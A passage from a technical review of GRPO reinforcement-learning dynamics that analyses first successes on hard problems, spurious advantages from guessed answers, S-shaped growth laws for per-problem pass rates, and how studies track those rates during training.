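This probability is 50% for one success, 25% for two and 3% for five. One success is therefore very weak evidence that the model has learned anything about the problem, and it takes about five to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. It also takes five with 64 samples on each side, but Zhu and colleagues counted a problem as solved after one.

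Even a lucky first success matters for training, though, because it gives the problem its first mixed group.

### What one success does to the model

A lone correct rollout gets the largest advantage possible for its group size, which is 2.65 in a group of eight and 7.94 in a group of 64.

The large advantage given to a rare success does not make up for its rarity. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* proves that, averaged over visits, the GRPO update shrinks in proportion to the pass rate as successes become rare. In a group of eight, the average update is about 175 times weaker at a pass rate of 0.001 than at 0.5, assuming the gradients of correct and wrong rollouts differ by the same amount at both rates. At the lower rate, almost all of the update comes from the one visit in 125 that contains a success.

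When a visit produces the first success, the update comes mostly from that one rollout. *ThinkPrior* (2026) shows that the squared advantages in a mixed group add up to the same total however many rollouts are correct. In a group of eight, each rollout accounts for an eighth of that total when four are correct, while a single correct rollout accounts for seven eighths of it.

Li and colleagues work out how noisy this makes the update. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the mean gradients of correct and wrong rollouts, and $V_1$ and $V_0$ their variances. For a group with $k$ correct rollouts, the squared ratio of signal to noise is

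$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{\lVert \mu_1-\mu_0 \rVert^2}{V_1/k + V_0/(G-k)}$$

With $k=1$, there is only one correct rollout, so averaging can't reduce the variance of the correct side. If the correct and wrong sides both have variance $V$, the denominator is $1.14V$ for one success in eight rollouts and $0.5V$ for four. A larger group hardly helps, because one success in 64 still gives $1.02V$. Li and colleagues state that the ratio rises with $k$, but under equal variances it rises only until half the rollouts are correct, because beyond that point there are fewer wrong rollouts than correct ones.

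In practice, an update from a single correct rollout cannot distinguish the step that solved the problem from any dead ends around it.

It is less clear how far one update can raise the pass rate. Common implementations of GRPO clip each token separately, so one success can make a whole sequence much more likely even if each token's probability rises only slightly. A rise of 2.3% in the probability of each of 100 tokens, far below the typical clipping limit of 20%, makes the sequence about ten times as likely. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) arrives at a much smaller gain by treating the rollout as one unit. It argues that a rollout stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by the clipping limit. If the model has only one way of solving the problem, that would raise a pass rate of 0.001 to 0.0012 and shorten the expected wait for the next success from 125 visits to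 105.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The checker sees only the final answer, so a first success may be a lucky guess. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, split the pass rate into two parts:

$$p = p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g$$

Here $p_r$ is the probability that the model reasons its way to the answer, and $p_g$ is the probability that it reaches the answer some other way, given that it does not reason its way there. A correct answer gets the same advantage either way. The part of the advantage that comes from guessing is called the spurious advantage.

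On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing alone gives $p_g = 0.25$. If the model reaches the answer by reasoning 1% of the time, only 4% of its correct rollouts come from reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that many ordinary mathematics problems can also be guessed, though less often. Of about 7,400 problems in the MATH training set, 56% have an answer from a small set of possibilities. For 24%, the answer is a whole number between −10 and 10, which a random guess from that range gets right 4.8% of the time.

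The effect on hard problems could be large. If a model reasons correctly on such a problem once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise guesses from that range, its pass rate is 4.9%. The first success then comes after about three visits instead of 125, and 98% of the time that success is a guess. This case is extreme, because a model that makes an error usually arrives at a particular wrong answer rather than picking a number at random. Wang and colleagues regard $p_g$ as close to zero for most open-ended mathematics.

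Even a tiny guessing rate matters when the pass rate is just as small. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a pass rate of 0.001. With 256 samples per problem, a model that guessed at random every time would answer 23% of the problems correctly at least once. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) documents AIME solutions that reach the right number through invalid mathematics.

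Such cases also occur on problems that models solve more often. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a blind human audit of 100 problems that four small models all answered correctly. For the model with the soundest reasoning, 60% of the solutions were valid, and in another 22% the model made an error and corrected it. Correct rollouts are probably less often sound on problems that a model almost never solves, because the model produces so few sound solutions to them.

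*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) offers a counterargument. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a correct answer after correct reasoning, $\beta$ the chance after flawed reasoning, and $p_c$ the share of rollouts with correct reasoning. In large groups, the average advantage of a rollout with correct reasoning approaches

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

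The average advantage of correct reasoning is positive whenever it reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Since advantages sum to zero, the average for flawed reasoning must then be negative. Lucky guesses get positive advantages, but the negative advantages of the many unlucky guesses in the same groups add up to slightly more.

That result concerns averages over many rollouts, but a first success is a single draw. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are guesses and one of them, "7", is right. The update makes "7" more likely the next time this problem comes up, and the seven other guesses less likely. The model gets no better or worse at reasoning in general. If this continues over later visits, the problem's pass rate could rise from near 0 to near 1 because the model has memorised the answer.

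## Why the pass rate of one problem rises along an S-shaped curve

After its first success, a problem has begun to produce mixed groups, and GRPO makes its correct rollouts more likely. The explanation's third claim is that the pass rate then rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A short calculation produces this S-shape for one problem trained by itself. The length of the slow start is much less certain, because it depends on how an update changes the model's probabilities, and reasonable assumptions about that give very different lengths.

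### From a limited update to a growth law

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive a growth law for the pass rate by extending a calculation of Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They idealise training in two ways. The model can set the probability of every possible answer freely, and groups are infinitely large, so the share of correct rollouts in a group is exactly $p$. Each update then chooses the new probabilities $\pi$ that maximize

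$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,A_y \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average advantage under the new model. The second is the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, which measures how much the update changes the distribution of answers. A large $\beta$ penalizes this change heavily, which keeps the update small. This penalty keeps the model close to its own previous version, whereas the KL penalty in GRPO's objective keeps it close to a fixed reference copy.

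Heckel and colleagues write the advantage as $A_y = w(p)\,(r_y - p)$, where $r_y$ is the reward and $w$ is a weight that depends on the algorithm. Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean, has $w = 1$. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so it has $w = 1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{A_y/\beta}$$

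where $Z$ is the same for every answer. All correct answers have the same advantage, so the update multiplies each of their probabilities by the same factor, and it therefore multiplies their sum $p$ by that factor too. The same goes for the wrong answers and $1-p$. In the ratio of the two, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{(A_{\text{correct}}-A_{\text{wrong}})/\beta}$$

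The difference between the two advantages is $w(p)(1-p) + w(p)\,p$, which is just $w(p)$. Taking logarithms, and writing $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the log-odds of success, gives

$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{old}} + \frac{w(p)}{\beta}$$

So the changes in log-odds add up over training, which is enough to produce the S-shape. With $w=1$ and $\beta=10$, every update multiplies the odds by about 1.105. One update then raises a pass rate of 1% by 0.10 percentage points, one of 50% by 2.5 points, and one of 99% by 0.09 points.

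If the updates are small, they can be treated as continuous. Then $dL/dt = w(p)/\beta$, and since $dL/dp = 1/(p(1-p))$,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\,w(p)$$

With $w=1$, this is a special case of the replicator equation, which biologists use for populations of competing types. Each type's share grows in proportion to its current size and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Here correct answers have a share of $p$ and a payoff of 1, and the average payoff is $p$, so their share grows at the rate $p(1-p)$. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the replicator equation more generally as the limit of certain policy updates as the step size goes to zero.

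### The curves for Dr. GRPO and GRPO

For $w=1$ the solution is the logistic curve:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\,e^{-t/\beta}}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting pass rate. Setting $\beta=1$ fixes the unit of time. The climb from 1% to 50% takes $\ln 99$, or 4.6 units, and the climb from 50% to 99% takes another 4.6.

For GRPO, the right-hand side of the growth law is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}/\beta$. Substituting $\psi = \arcsin\sqrt{p}$ turns it into $d\psi/dt = 1/(2\beta)$, so $\psi$ grows at a constant speed and

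$$p(t) = \sin^2\!\Big(\frac{t}{2\beta} + \arcsin\sqrt{p_0}\Big)$$

until $p$ reaches 1. The climb from 1% to 50% takes only 1.4 units. The pass rate gets all the way to 1 after 2.9, while the logistic curve only approaches it.

Much of GRPO's advantage in this comparison comes from taking larger steps, because its weight is never below 2. Heckel and colleagues make the comparison fairer by giving every algorithm the same total weight, measured as the area under $w(p)$ between the starting pass rate and 1. The climb from 1% to 50% then takes 4.0 units under GRPO and 4.5 under $w=1$. They also prove that, for a fixed total, no other weight reaches the target sooner than GRPO's.

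The length of the plateau depends on how fast the pass rate grows when it is near zero. Under $w=1$, a pass rate far below 1 grows exponentially, and each tenfold reduction in the starting pass rate adds 2.3 units to the time it takes to reach 50%. Under GRPO, that time is at most $\pi/2$, or 1.57 units, however low the pass rate starts. Taken literally, GRPO's formula therefore gives almost no plateau, and a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts would reach 50% almost as soon as one it solves once in a hundred.

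A related result explains why GRPO favours hard problems so strongly. Davis and Recht showed in 2025 that an algorithm with weight $w(p)$ in effect maximizes the average over problems of a function $F(p)$ whose slope is $w(p)$. For $w=1$ that function is the pass rate itself. For GRPO it is

$$F(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

Raising one problem's pass rate from 0% to 1% increases GRPO's objective by 0.20, ten times as much as the 0.02 from raising another's from 50% to 51%, though both changes add the same amount to the average pass rate. The result holds only for rewards with two values. Heckel and colleagues note that no such function exists for rewards with partial credit.

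### How long the plateau lasts if the parameters limit the update

The KL penalty limits how much an update changes the distribution of answers. Optimizers used in practice instead control how far the parameters move, which can lead to a very different plateau.

The simplest example is a model with one parameter $\theta$ per problem, called a logit, which equals the log-odds of success. The slope of the pass rate is then $dp/d\theta = p(1-p)$. Plain gradient ascent on $p$ moves $\theta$ at a speed equal to this slope, and the slope also determines how much $p$ changes when $\theta$ moves. The factor therefore enters twice:

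$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

The time from $p_0$ to 50% follows by integration:

$$t = \frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

Starting from 1%, this climb takes about 108 units of time. GRPO divides the gradient by the standard deviation, which changes the speed to $(p(1-p))^{3/2}$ and shortens the same climb to about 20 units.

| Starting pass rate | KL-limited, $w=1$ | KL-limited, GRPO | Single logit, $w=1$ | Single logit, GRPO |
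|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 1.4 | 108 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1.5 | 1,013 | 63 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 1.6 | 10,017 | 200 |

*Time to reach a pass rate of 50%, with infinitely large groups.*

The KL-limited and single-logit models use different time units ($\beta$ sets one and the learning rate the other), so 108 against 4.6 does not mean that one is 23 times slower in practice. The columns can be compared by how the time grows down each one. When the starting pass rate falls by a factor of 100, the time doubles in the first column, hardly changes in the second, grows about 93-fold in the third, and grows tenfold in the fourth.

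The length of the slow start relative to the steep part also doesn't depend on units. Under the KL limit with $w=1$, the pass rate takes about as long to go from 0.1% to 10% as from 10% to 90%. With a single logit and $w=1$, the first stretch takes 38 times as long as the second. On a graph, the KL-limit curve would look like a gentle S, and the single-logit curve would look like a flat line with a sudden step at the end.

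The two models differ because doubling a probability of 0.001 hardly changes the overall distribution of answers. A KL limit therefore allows a large change in log-odds when $p$ is near zero, whereas a limit on parameter movement does not loosen as $p$ gets small.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that extends the single-logit law to models where fixed features of each answer determine its probability through a softmax. If each problem has exactly one correct answer, the length of the gradient of a problem's pass rate is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. Under plain gradient ascent on that problem, the pass rate grows at a rate equal to the square of this length, which is at most a constant times $p^2(1-p)^2$. Long plateaus are therefore not limited to models with one parameter.

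It is unclear which column best describes a language model, because its features change as it trains and many different answers can be correct. The optimizer also affects the curve's shape. If AdamW's rescaling of steps kept a single logit moving at a constant speed, the curve would be logistic again. But in a real batch, other problems contribute to the same gradients, so the rescaling would not adjust to one hard problem.

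All four laws still give an S-shape, because the speed is zero at pass rates of 0 and 1, positive in between, and largest at one half. An algorithm can avoid the slow start by giving hard problems enough extra weight. With $w = 1/p$, one of the weights that Heckel and colleagues study, the growth law becomes $dp/dt = (1-p)/\beta$ and the pass rate rises fastest at the beginning. For the usual algorithms, an S-shaped curve is weak evidence for any one of these models over the others. Measuring how the plateau lengthens as the starting pass rate falls would be a better test.

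### Finite groups bring the plateau back

GRPO's curve has no plateau partly because the analysis assumes infinitely large groups. At a pass rate of 0.001, every such group would have a success share of 0.001. In a real group of eight rollouts, the share is either 0 or at least 0.125.

With $k$ correct rollouts, a group pushes the model from wrong answers towards correct ones with strength $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Bay and Yearick average this over the possible values of $k$:

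$$c_G(p) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom{G}{k}p^k(1-p)^{G-k}\sqrt{k(G-k)}$$

For large groups, this expected coefficient approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the expression in the growth law. If $p$ is far below $1/G$, almost all of the sum comes from groups with exactly one success. Such a group occurs with probability of about $Gp$ and has strength $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so

$$c_G(p) \approx p\sqrt{G-1}$$

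The coefficient shrinks in proportion to $p$, and no longer to $\sqrt{p}$.

| Pass rate | Infinite group | Group of eight | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 93% |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.21 | 70% |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.12 | 54% |
| 1% | 0.099 | 0.026 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 0.032 | 0.0026 | 8% |

At a pass rate of 0.1%, the infinite-group formula overstates the average update twelvefold. The error shrinks slowly as groups get larger. With 64 rollouts, the coefficient at 0.1% is 0.0078, a quarter of the infinite-group value. Bay and Yearick calculate that even a problem with a pass rate of 5% needs 69 rollouts per group to reach 95% of its infinite-group value.

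*Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion using $\psi = \arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which grows at constant speed in GRPO's solution. It shows that GRPO's expected update is nearly uniform in $\psi$, except on a ramp at each end where it falls to zero. Each ramp is about $1/\sqrt{G}$ wide in $\psi$. The lower ramp covers pass rates up to about 12% for groups of eight and up to about 1.6% for groups of 64. So most of what would look like a plateau lies within the lower ramp, where the infinite-group formula fails.

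With $c_8(p)$ in the KL-limited growth law, $dp/dt \approx 2.65\,p/\beta$ when $p$ is near zero, so early growth is again exponential. The pass rate takes 2.0 time units to reach 50% from a start of 1%, 2.9 from 0.1% and 3.8 from 0.01%. Each tenfold reduction in the starting pass rate adds about 0.87 units, so the curve still has a plateau, but a shorter one than under $w=1$.

The effect is much larger with a single logit. Starting from a pass rate of 0.1%, GRPO with groups of eight needs about 390 units to reach 50%, compared with 63 in the infinite-group formula. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it needs about 1,160. This fits Bay and Yearick's simulation of training on 6,000 problems with one logit each, in which GRPO raised the pass rates of the hardest problems but Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

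For $w=1$, group size has almost no effect on the average update, so small groups do not cause the plateau. The update's expected strength is exactly $p(1-p)(G-1)/G$, so a group of eight gives seven eighths of the infinite-group value at every pass rate.

Heckel and colleagues correct for rare successes differently. They argue that when $p$ is small, the model needs about $1/p$ rollouts to produce a success, so they multiply the growth rate by $p$. With this correction, the rise from 1% to 50% takes 17.9 time units instead of 1.4 under GRPO, and 103 instead of 4.6 under $w=1$.

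This correction appears to be too large. Under $w=1$ it counts the rarity of successes twice, because the factor $p(1-p)$ in the growth law already includes it. Under GRPO it combines the low chance of a mixed group with the strength of an infinite group, $\sqrt{p}$, although a real mixed group always has a strength of at least $\sqrt{G-1}/G$. This gives growth proportional to $p^{3/2}$, whereas the exact average gives growth proportional to $p$. Rare successes also make updates noisier, which may force a developer to use smaller steps, but that is a separate effect.

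These equations describe averages. At low pass rates, nearly all of the update comes from the rare visits that contain a success, so each problem could stay flat and then move in jumps even while the average over many hard problems follows a smooth curve. The S-curve describes a single problem better once most of its groups contain both successes and failures, which for groups of eight happens at a pass rate of about 8%.

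### When a reference model stops the rise

The log-odds add up because the KL penalty in the growth law moves along with the model. After each update, the new model becomes the one from which the next update measures its distance. Mroueh studies the case where the distance always refers to a fixed reference model, usually the model before training. Write $\lambda$ for the weight of this penalty and $L_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's log-odds on the problem. Solving each round of training exactly, as before, gives

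$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\lambda\sqrt{p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})}}$$

Here each round replaces the previous gain instead of adding to it. (Mroueh also puts a tiny constant under the square root, which keeps the formula finite at 0 and 1.)

If the pass rate settles, it settles at a fixed point, a value that the formula leaves unchanged. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time and $\lambda=2$. The pass rate goes to 47% in the first round and 41% in the second, and then stays there. Mroueh proves that every fixed point lies above the reference model's pass rate, because the term added to $L_{\text{ref}}$ is always positive. A pass rate of exactly 0 stays at 0. There can be several fixed points, and a pass rate of 1 is almost always one of them.

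The pass rate does not always settle. In a divergent case that Mroueh reports, with $\lambda=5$ and a starting pass rate of 0.1%, the formula takes the pass rate to 35%, then 0.15%, then 14%. A low pass rate produces a large advantage and so a large gain, but at the higher pass rate the advantage is small, and the next round returns the pass rate almost to its starting value.

These swings result from solving each round completely. If an update is penalised both for moving away from the reference model and for moving away from the previous model, the log-odds change smoothly:

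$$\frac{dL}{dt} \;\propto\; w(p) - \lambda\,(L - L_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the earlier growth law, and the second moves the model back towards the reference. The pass rate stops rising where the two terms balance, which is again one of Mroueh's fixed points. In the divergent example, the pass rate would rise smoothly from 0.1% to about 0.9% and stop.

A strong enough KL penalty can make a problem's pass rate level off well below 1, but the penalties used in practice are far too weak. GRPO's weight is at least 2, so the penalty balances the reward only after the log-odds have risen by at least $2/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ that is a rise of at least 20, which multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million. DeepSeek used $\lambda = 0.001$, and *DAPO* has no KL penalty. If a pass rate levels off at 60% in such a run, the cause must be something other than the KL penalty.

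Mroueh tested the theory by training a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K for one pass with $\lambda=0.1$. The average pass rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. At that $\lambda$, the predicted fixed point is above 99.8% even for a problem that the reference model solves once in a million attempts. The pass rates moved closer to their predicted fixed points before stalling, and Mroueh attributes the remaining gap to computational and statistical errors. The test is also indirect, because the model never trained on the test problems. Any change in their pass rates came from updates on other problems, which the theory does not include.

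### What the growth law leaves out

The derivation ignores clipping, which matters most where GRPO's formula gives the largest updates. At a pass rate of 0.001, a single KL-limited update with $\beta=10$ would add 3.2 to the log-odds, multiplying the odds by about 24. If clipping stopped the probability of a correct rollout from rising by more than 20% in one round, the log-odds could gain only about 0.18, whatever the weight. The pass rate would then grow at most exponentially near zero, much as it does with finite groups. Clipping each token separately would allow a larger rise. Mroueh considers it technically difficult to extend the theory to clipped objectives.

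The assumption of freely adjustable probabilities is also strong. The idealised update raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, including answers the model has never sampled. A real update can only reinforce the rollouts in the group, and whether other correct answers also become more likely depends on what they have in common with those rollouts. This makes little difference if the model has one rare way of solving the problem, but if it has thousands, each even rarer, the first success may raise the pass rate far less than the law predicts.

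Finally, the law describes one problem in isolation. With plain gradient ascent on the sum of all pass rates, the pass rate of problem $i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \sum_j \nabla_\theta p_i \cdot \nabla_\theta p_j$$

and the isolated law keeps only the term with $j=i$. Ge and colleagues provide some support for this. In training runs on GSM8K and MATH, they found that the gradients of different problems were nearly orthogonal, so that an update for one problem had little effect on another. The overlap grew late in training.

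However, even nearly orthogonal gradients can let other problems strongly affect a hard problem's growth, because its own gradient is so small. Suppose each problem's gradient has length $p(1-p)$, as with a single logit. A problem with a pass rate of 0.001 then contributes about one millionth to its own growth rate. Another problem with a pass rate of 0.5 contributes 0.00025 times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A cosine of 0.004 makes the two contributions equal, and a training set may have thousands of other problems. Some of their contributions could be negative and partly cancel the rest, but if most have the same sign, they would determine when the hard problem leaves its plateau.

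The agents in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) have to learn to change course after their own failures, in games that follow different rules. A successful group on any rule strengthens the same mechanism, so success on one rule also helps with the others. The pass rates on all the rules could still follow S-shaped curves, but they would rise together, and the pass rate on a rule could start to rise before the agents first succeed on it.

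## What recorded pass rates of single problems show

If the growth laws above describe real training, the measured pass rate of a hard problem should stay near zero, then climb steeply and level off near 1. Every GRPO run produces the data to check this, because it counts the correct rollouts each time it trains on a problem. Several research teams have used these counts, mostly to decide which problems to train on next.

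The evidence in the following studies consists of changes between coarse states such as "unsolved" and "partly solved", a few example curves, and averages over groups of problems. None of the studies fits an S-curve to single problems.

### The error in a measured pass rate

With eight rollouts, the observed pass rate moves in steps of 12.5 percentage points. Its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{G}}$$

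| True pass rate | $G=8$ | $G=32$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 points | 1.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 10% | 10.6 points | 5.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 50% | 17.7 points | 8.8 points | 6.3 points |

At a true pass rate of 10%, the standard error of an estimate from eight rollouts is larger than the pass rate itself. The group contains no correct rollouts on 43% of visits, one on 38%, two on 15%, and three or more on 4%.

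Changes between visits are even noisier because both measurements have errors. Suppose a problem's pass rate stays at 50% for 15 visits. Any two consecutive measurements have a 7.7% chance of differing by at least 50 points, so the record will contain about one such jump on average. That jump can be mistaken for a flip if it is upward, or for forgetting if it is downward.

Long gaps between visits to a problem can also make a gradual rise look sudden. A run that draws 256 of 7,500 problems per step returns to each one about every 29 steps. If a pass rate rose steadily from 10% to 90% between two visits, the record would show a single jump.

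### Example curves of single problems

Kong, Guo and colleagues plot the pass rates of a few individual problems in *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight rollouts each time a problem was visited. Their ordinary GRPO run lasted 110 steps of 1,024 problems, or about 15 visits per problem. The plotted pass rates trend upwards but fluctuate considerably. With this many visits and rollouts, chance alone would produce fluctuations of 50 percentage points on a problem of medium difficulty.

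They also compare two problems, A and B, for which every answer in the last recorded group was correct. The model needed 25 visits to A to get eight out of eight, and six visits to B. In a separate sample of 32 answers per problem, it solved A 22 times (69%) and B every time. Kong and colleagues conclude that A is harder and that a single group can fail to show this, which seems right.

However, A's record is not evidence that its pass rate rose. A problem with a constant pass rate of 69% produces a group with every answer right on 5% of visits, and has a 72% chance of producing at least one such group within 25 visits. A could therefore have reached "100%" without the model getting any better at it.

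They reduce the noise by judging a problem's difficulty from its whole history, but the same averaging would blur the shape of a learning curve. If the model fails a problem on its first ten visits and solves it on every later one, the running average rises slowly despite the sudden change, reaching only 50% at visit 20 and 67% at visit 30.

### Moves between unsolved, partly solved and solved

A coarser approach classifies each group of rollouts as all wrong, mixed or all right. In *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) model a problem's progress as moves between these states. They trained language models on the 7,500 MATH problems and on 2,000 Countdown puzzles (reaching a target number by arithmetic), and vision-language models on 2,101 geometry problems with diagrams. They used eight rollouts for each measurement.

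The analysis uses a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a problem's next state depends only on its current one, through a table of transition probabilities. The state is hidden only when the run does not visit the problem, because the model assumes that the eight rollouts from a visit show the state exactly.

That assumption makes sampling noise look like progress. A problem with a constant pass rate of 5% counts as unsolved on 66% of visits and partly solved on the other 34%, so it keeps moving between the two states even though the language model hasn't changed.

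Each problem has its own transition table, which the method updates after every training step. Let $\alpha_t(i,j)$ be the running count of moves from state $j$ to state $i$. The update is

$$\alpha_t = \lambda\,\alpha_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha_0 + \xi_t$$

where $\xi_t$ is the newly observed move and $\alpha_0$ gives every possible move a starting count of 1. The factor $\lambda$ makes old observations fade. It is 0.7 for MATH and 0.5 for the other two tasks.

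Mao and colleagues do not report typical values of the estimated transition probabilities, which would be hard to interpret anyway. If a problem is partly solved at every step, its count for staying in that state levels off at $1+1/(1-\lambda)$, or 4.33 for $\lambda=0.7$, while the two counts for leaving stay at 1 each. The estimated chance of staying is then 4.33/6.33, or 68%, even though the problem has never left that state. With $\lambda=0.5$ it is 60%. These estimates are useful for choosing the next batch, but they greatly understate how long a stable problem stays in the same state.

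The paper plots the overall accuracy of its predictions and describes it as high throughout training, but doesn't give a single figure. The figure of about 90% that it reports is the share of partly solved problems in the batches that the method selected on many tasks, not the overall accuracy. In such a batch, a rule that always predicted "partly solved" would also be right about 90% of the time.

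A better test included problems whether or not the method had selected them. After each training step on Countdown with a 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers checked the predictions on 256 random problems and on the 256 problems that the method ranked as most likely to be unsolved. The predictions were more accurate on the second set. Problems that look unsolved therefore tend to stay that way for a while, which must be true for the explanation to hold.

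The researchers also tried starting counts that made backward moves less likely, favoured staying put, or ruled out direct jumps between unsolved and solved. Some of these assumptions helped slightly early in training, when data were scarce. The benefit faded later as prediction accuracy fell, which the researchers think may be because the assumptions did not match the real dynamics.

Backward moves can also happen by chance, without forgetting. If a problem's pass rate stays at 90%, it gives an all-right group on 43% of visits, and the next group is mixed 57% of the time. The counts of first successes gained and lost in the "zero-to-one" study are ambiguous in the same way.

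Giving all past moves equal weight ($\lambda=1$) also made the predictions worse, so the transition probabilities probably change during training. They would change if problems followed an S-curve, since a problem moves rarely on its plateau and often in the middle of its rise, but they would also change under almost any other pattern of improvement.

Dividing pass rates into more than three states made the predictions worse, which Mao and colleagues attributed to having too few observations per state. More states might have shown more of the rise in pass rate.

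### How long a unanimous problem stays unanimous

*Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced GRESO, which skips a problem when all the rollouts in each of its recent groups got the same reward. This saves rollouts only if such problems usually keep producing groups with identical rewards.

In the tool-calling runs by Liu and colleagues, problems whose sampled answers were all correct usually stayed that way. If these problems all had the same pass rate, it would have to be about 97% or more in one set-up and 99% or more in the other to match the measured persistence.

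This fits the flat top of an S-curve, but it is weak evidence for the whole curve because many of these problems may have been easy from the start. All-right and all-wrong groups would also be very persistent if every problem kept its initial pass rate throughout training.

A problem's recent results do not always predict its next ones. In *Train at Moving Edge* (2026), GRESO became slower later in training, which the paper links to outdated records. GRESO increasingly chose problems that had recently given mixed groups but no longer did. The model may have finished learning the easier ones between visits.

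*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) assumes that problems move from a pass rate near 0 through one half to near 1, so its sampling rule keeps hard problems with rare successes and drops nearly solved ones. The usual direction is almost certainly upwards when the average reward is rising, but state changes at this resolution do not show whether a problem moves through intermediate pass rates quickly or slowly.

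### Log-odds as a random walk

A finer model treats the pass rate as a continuous quantity. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Meets Curriculum*, track each problem's log-odds of success ($L$), the quantity that grows steadily in the simplest growth law. They assume that it follows a random walk:

$$L_t = L_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad w_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, Q_t), \qquad Q_t = \gamma\,\lVert\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}\rVert$$

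The variance $Q_t$ is proportional to the size of the last parameter update, with $\gamma$ a constant, so the estimate becomes less certain after a large update. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, then combines the old estimate with each new group. If $P$ is the variance of the old estimate and $R$ that of the measurement, the new estimate moves the fraction

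$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{G\,p(1-p)}$$

of the way towards the measured log-odds. With eight rollouts, $R$ is 0.5 at a pass rate of one half and 1.4 at 10%, so the filter gives less weight to groups from hard problems.

The steps of this random walk average zero, so between visits to a problem, the filter predicts no change in the problem's log-odds, while its uncertainty about them grows. The simplest growth law instead predicts that the log-odds drift steadily upward. Adding a drift term to the filter and checking whether its predictions improve would test that law directly.

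The filter can also barely distinguish between pass rates on the plateau. To keep $R$ finite, it never uses a pass rate below $1/(2G)$, or 6.25% for eight rollouts, in the formula. Problems with pass rates of 0.01% and 5% therefore get the same measurement error, although the growth laws differ most in their predictions between those two values.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues compared their Kalman filter's pass rate predictions with those of an earlier method from *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The earlier method describes each pass rate by a probability distribution based on past successes and failures, giving less weight to older results. On mathematics problems with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, its predictions were off by about 40 percentage points on average. The Kalman filter's error was substantially lower throughout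 training.

An error of 40 points is large. Predicting 50% for every problem would never be off by more than 50 points, and would be off by 25 on average if the observed rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Part of the earlier method's error is deliberate, because it draws its predictions at random from the range of plausible values so that it tries uncertain problems more often. The filter's lower error shows that it forecasts better, but is only weak evidence that log-odds follow a random walk.

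Even a forecaster who knew a problem's true pass rate would not predict the recorded rate exactly, because each group is a small sample. If the true pass rate is 50%, the share of correct rollouts in a group of eight differs from it by 14 points on average.

Qu and colleagues report a strong rank correlation between predicted and observed pass rates over training, so their method puts problems in roughly the right order of difficulty. The problems could keep that order whether their pass rates rose gradually or suddenly.

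### Average curves for easy and hard problems

Grouping problems by their starting pass rate gives much better measurements. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, did this for MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each problem from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The model solved 410 problems at least once but no more than 75% of the time, never solved 63, and solved the remaining 27 more than 75% of the time. They then trained it with GRPO and two other algorithms for 8,000 updates, again sampling 32 answers per problem every 160 updates.

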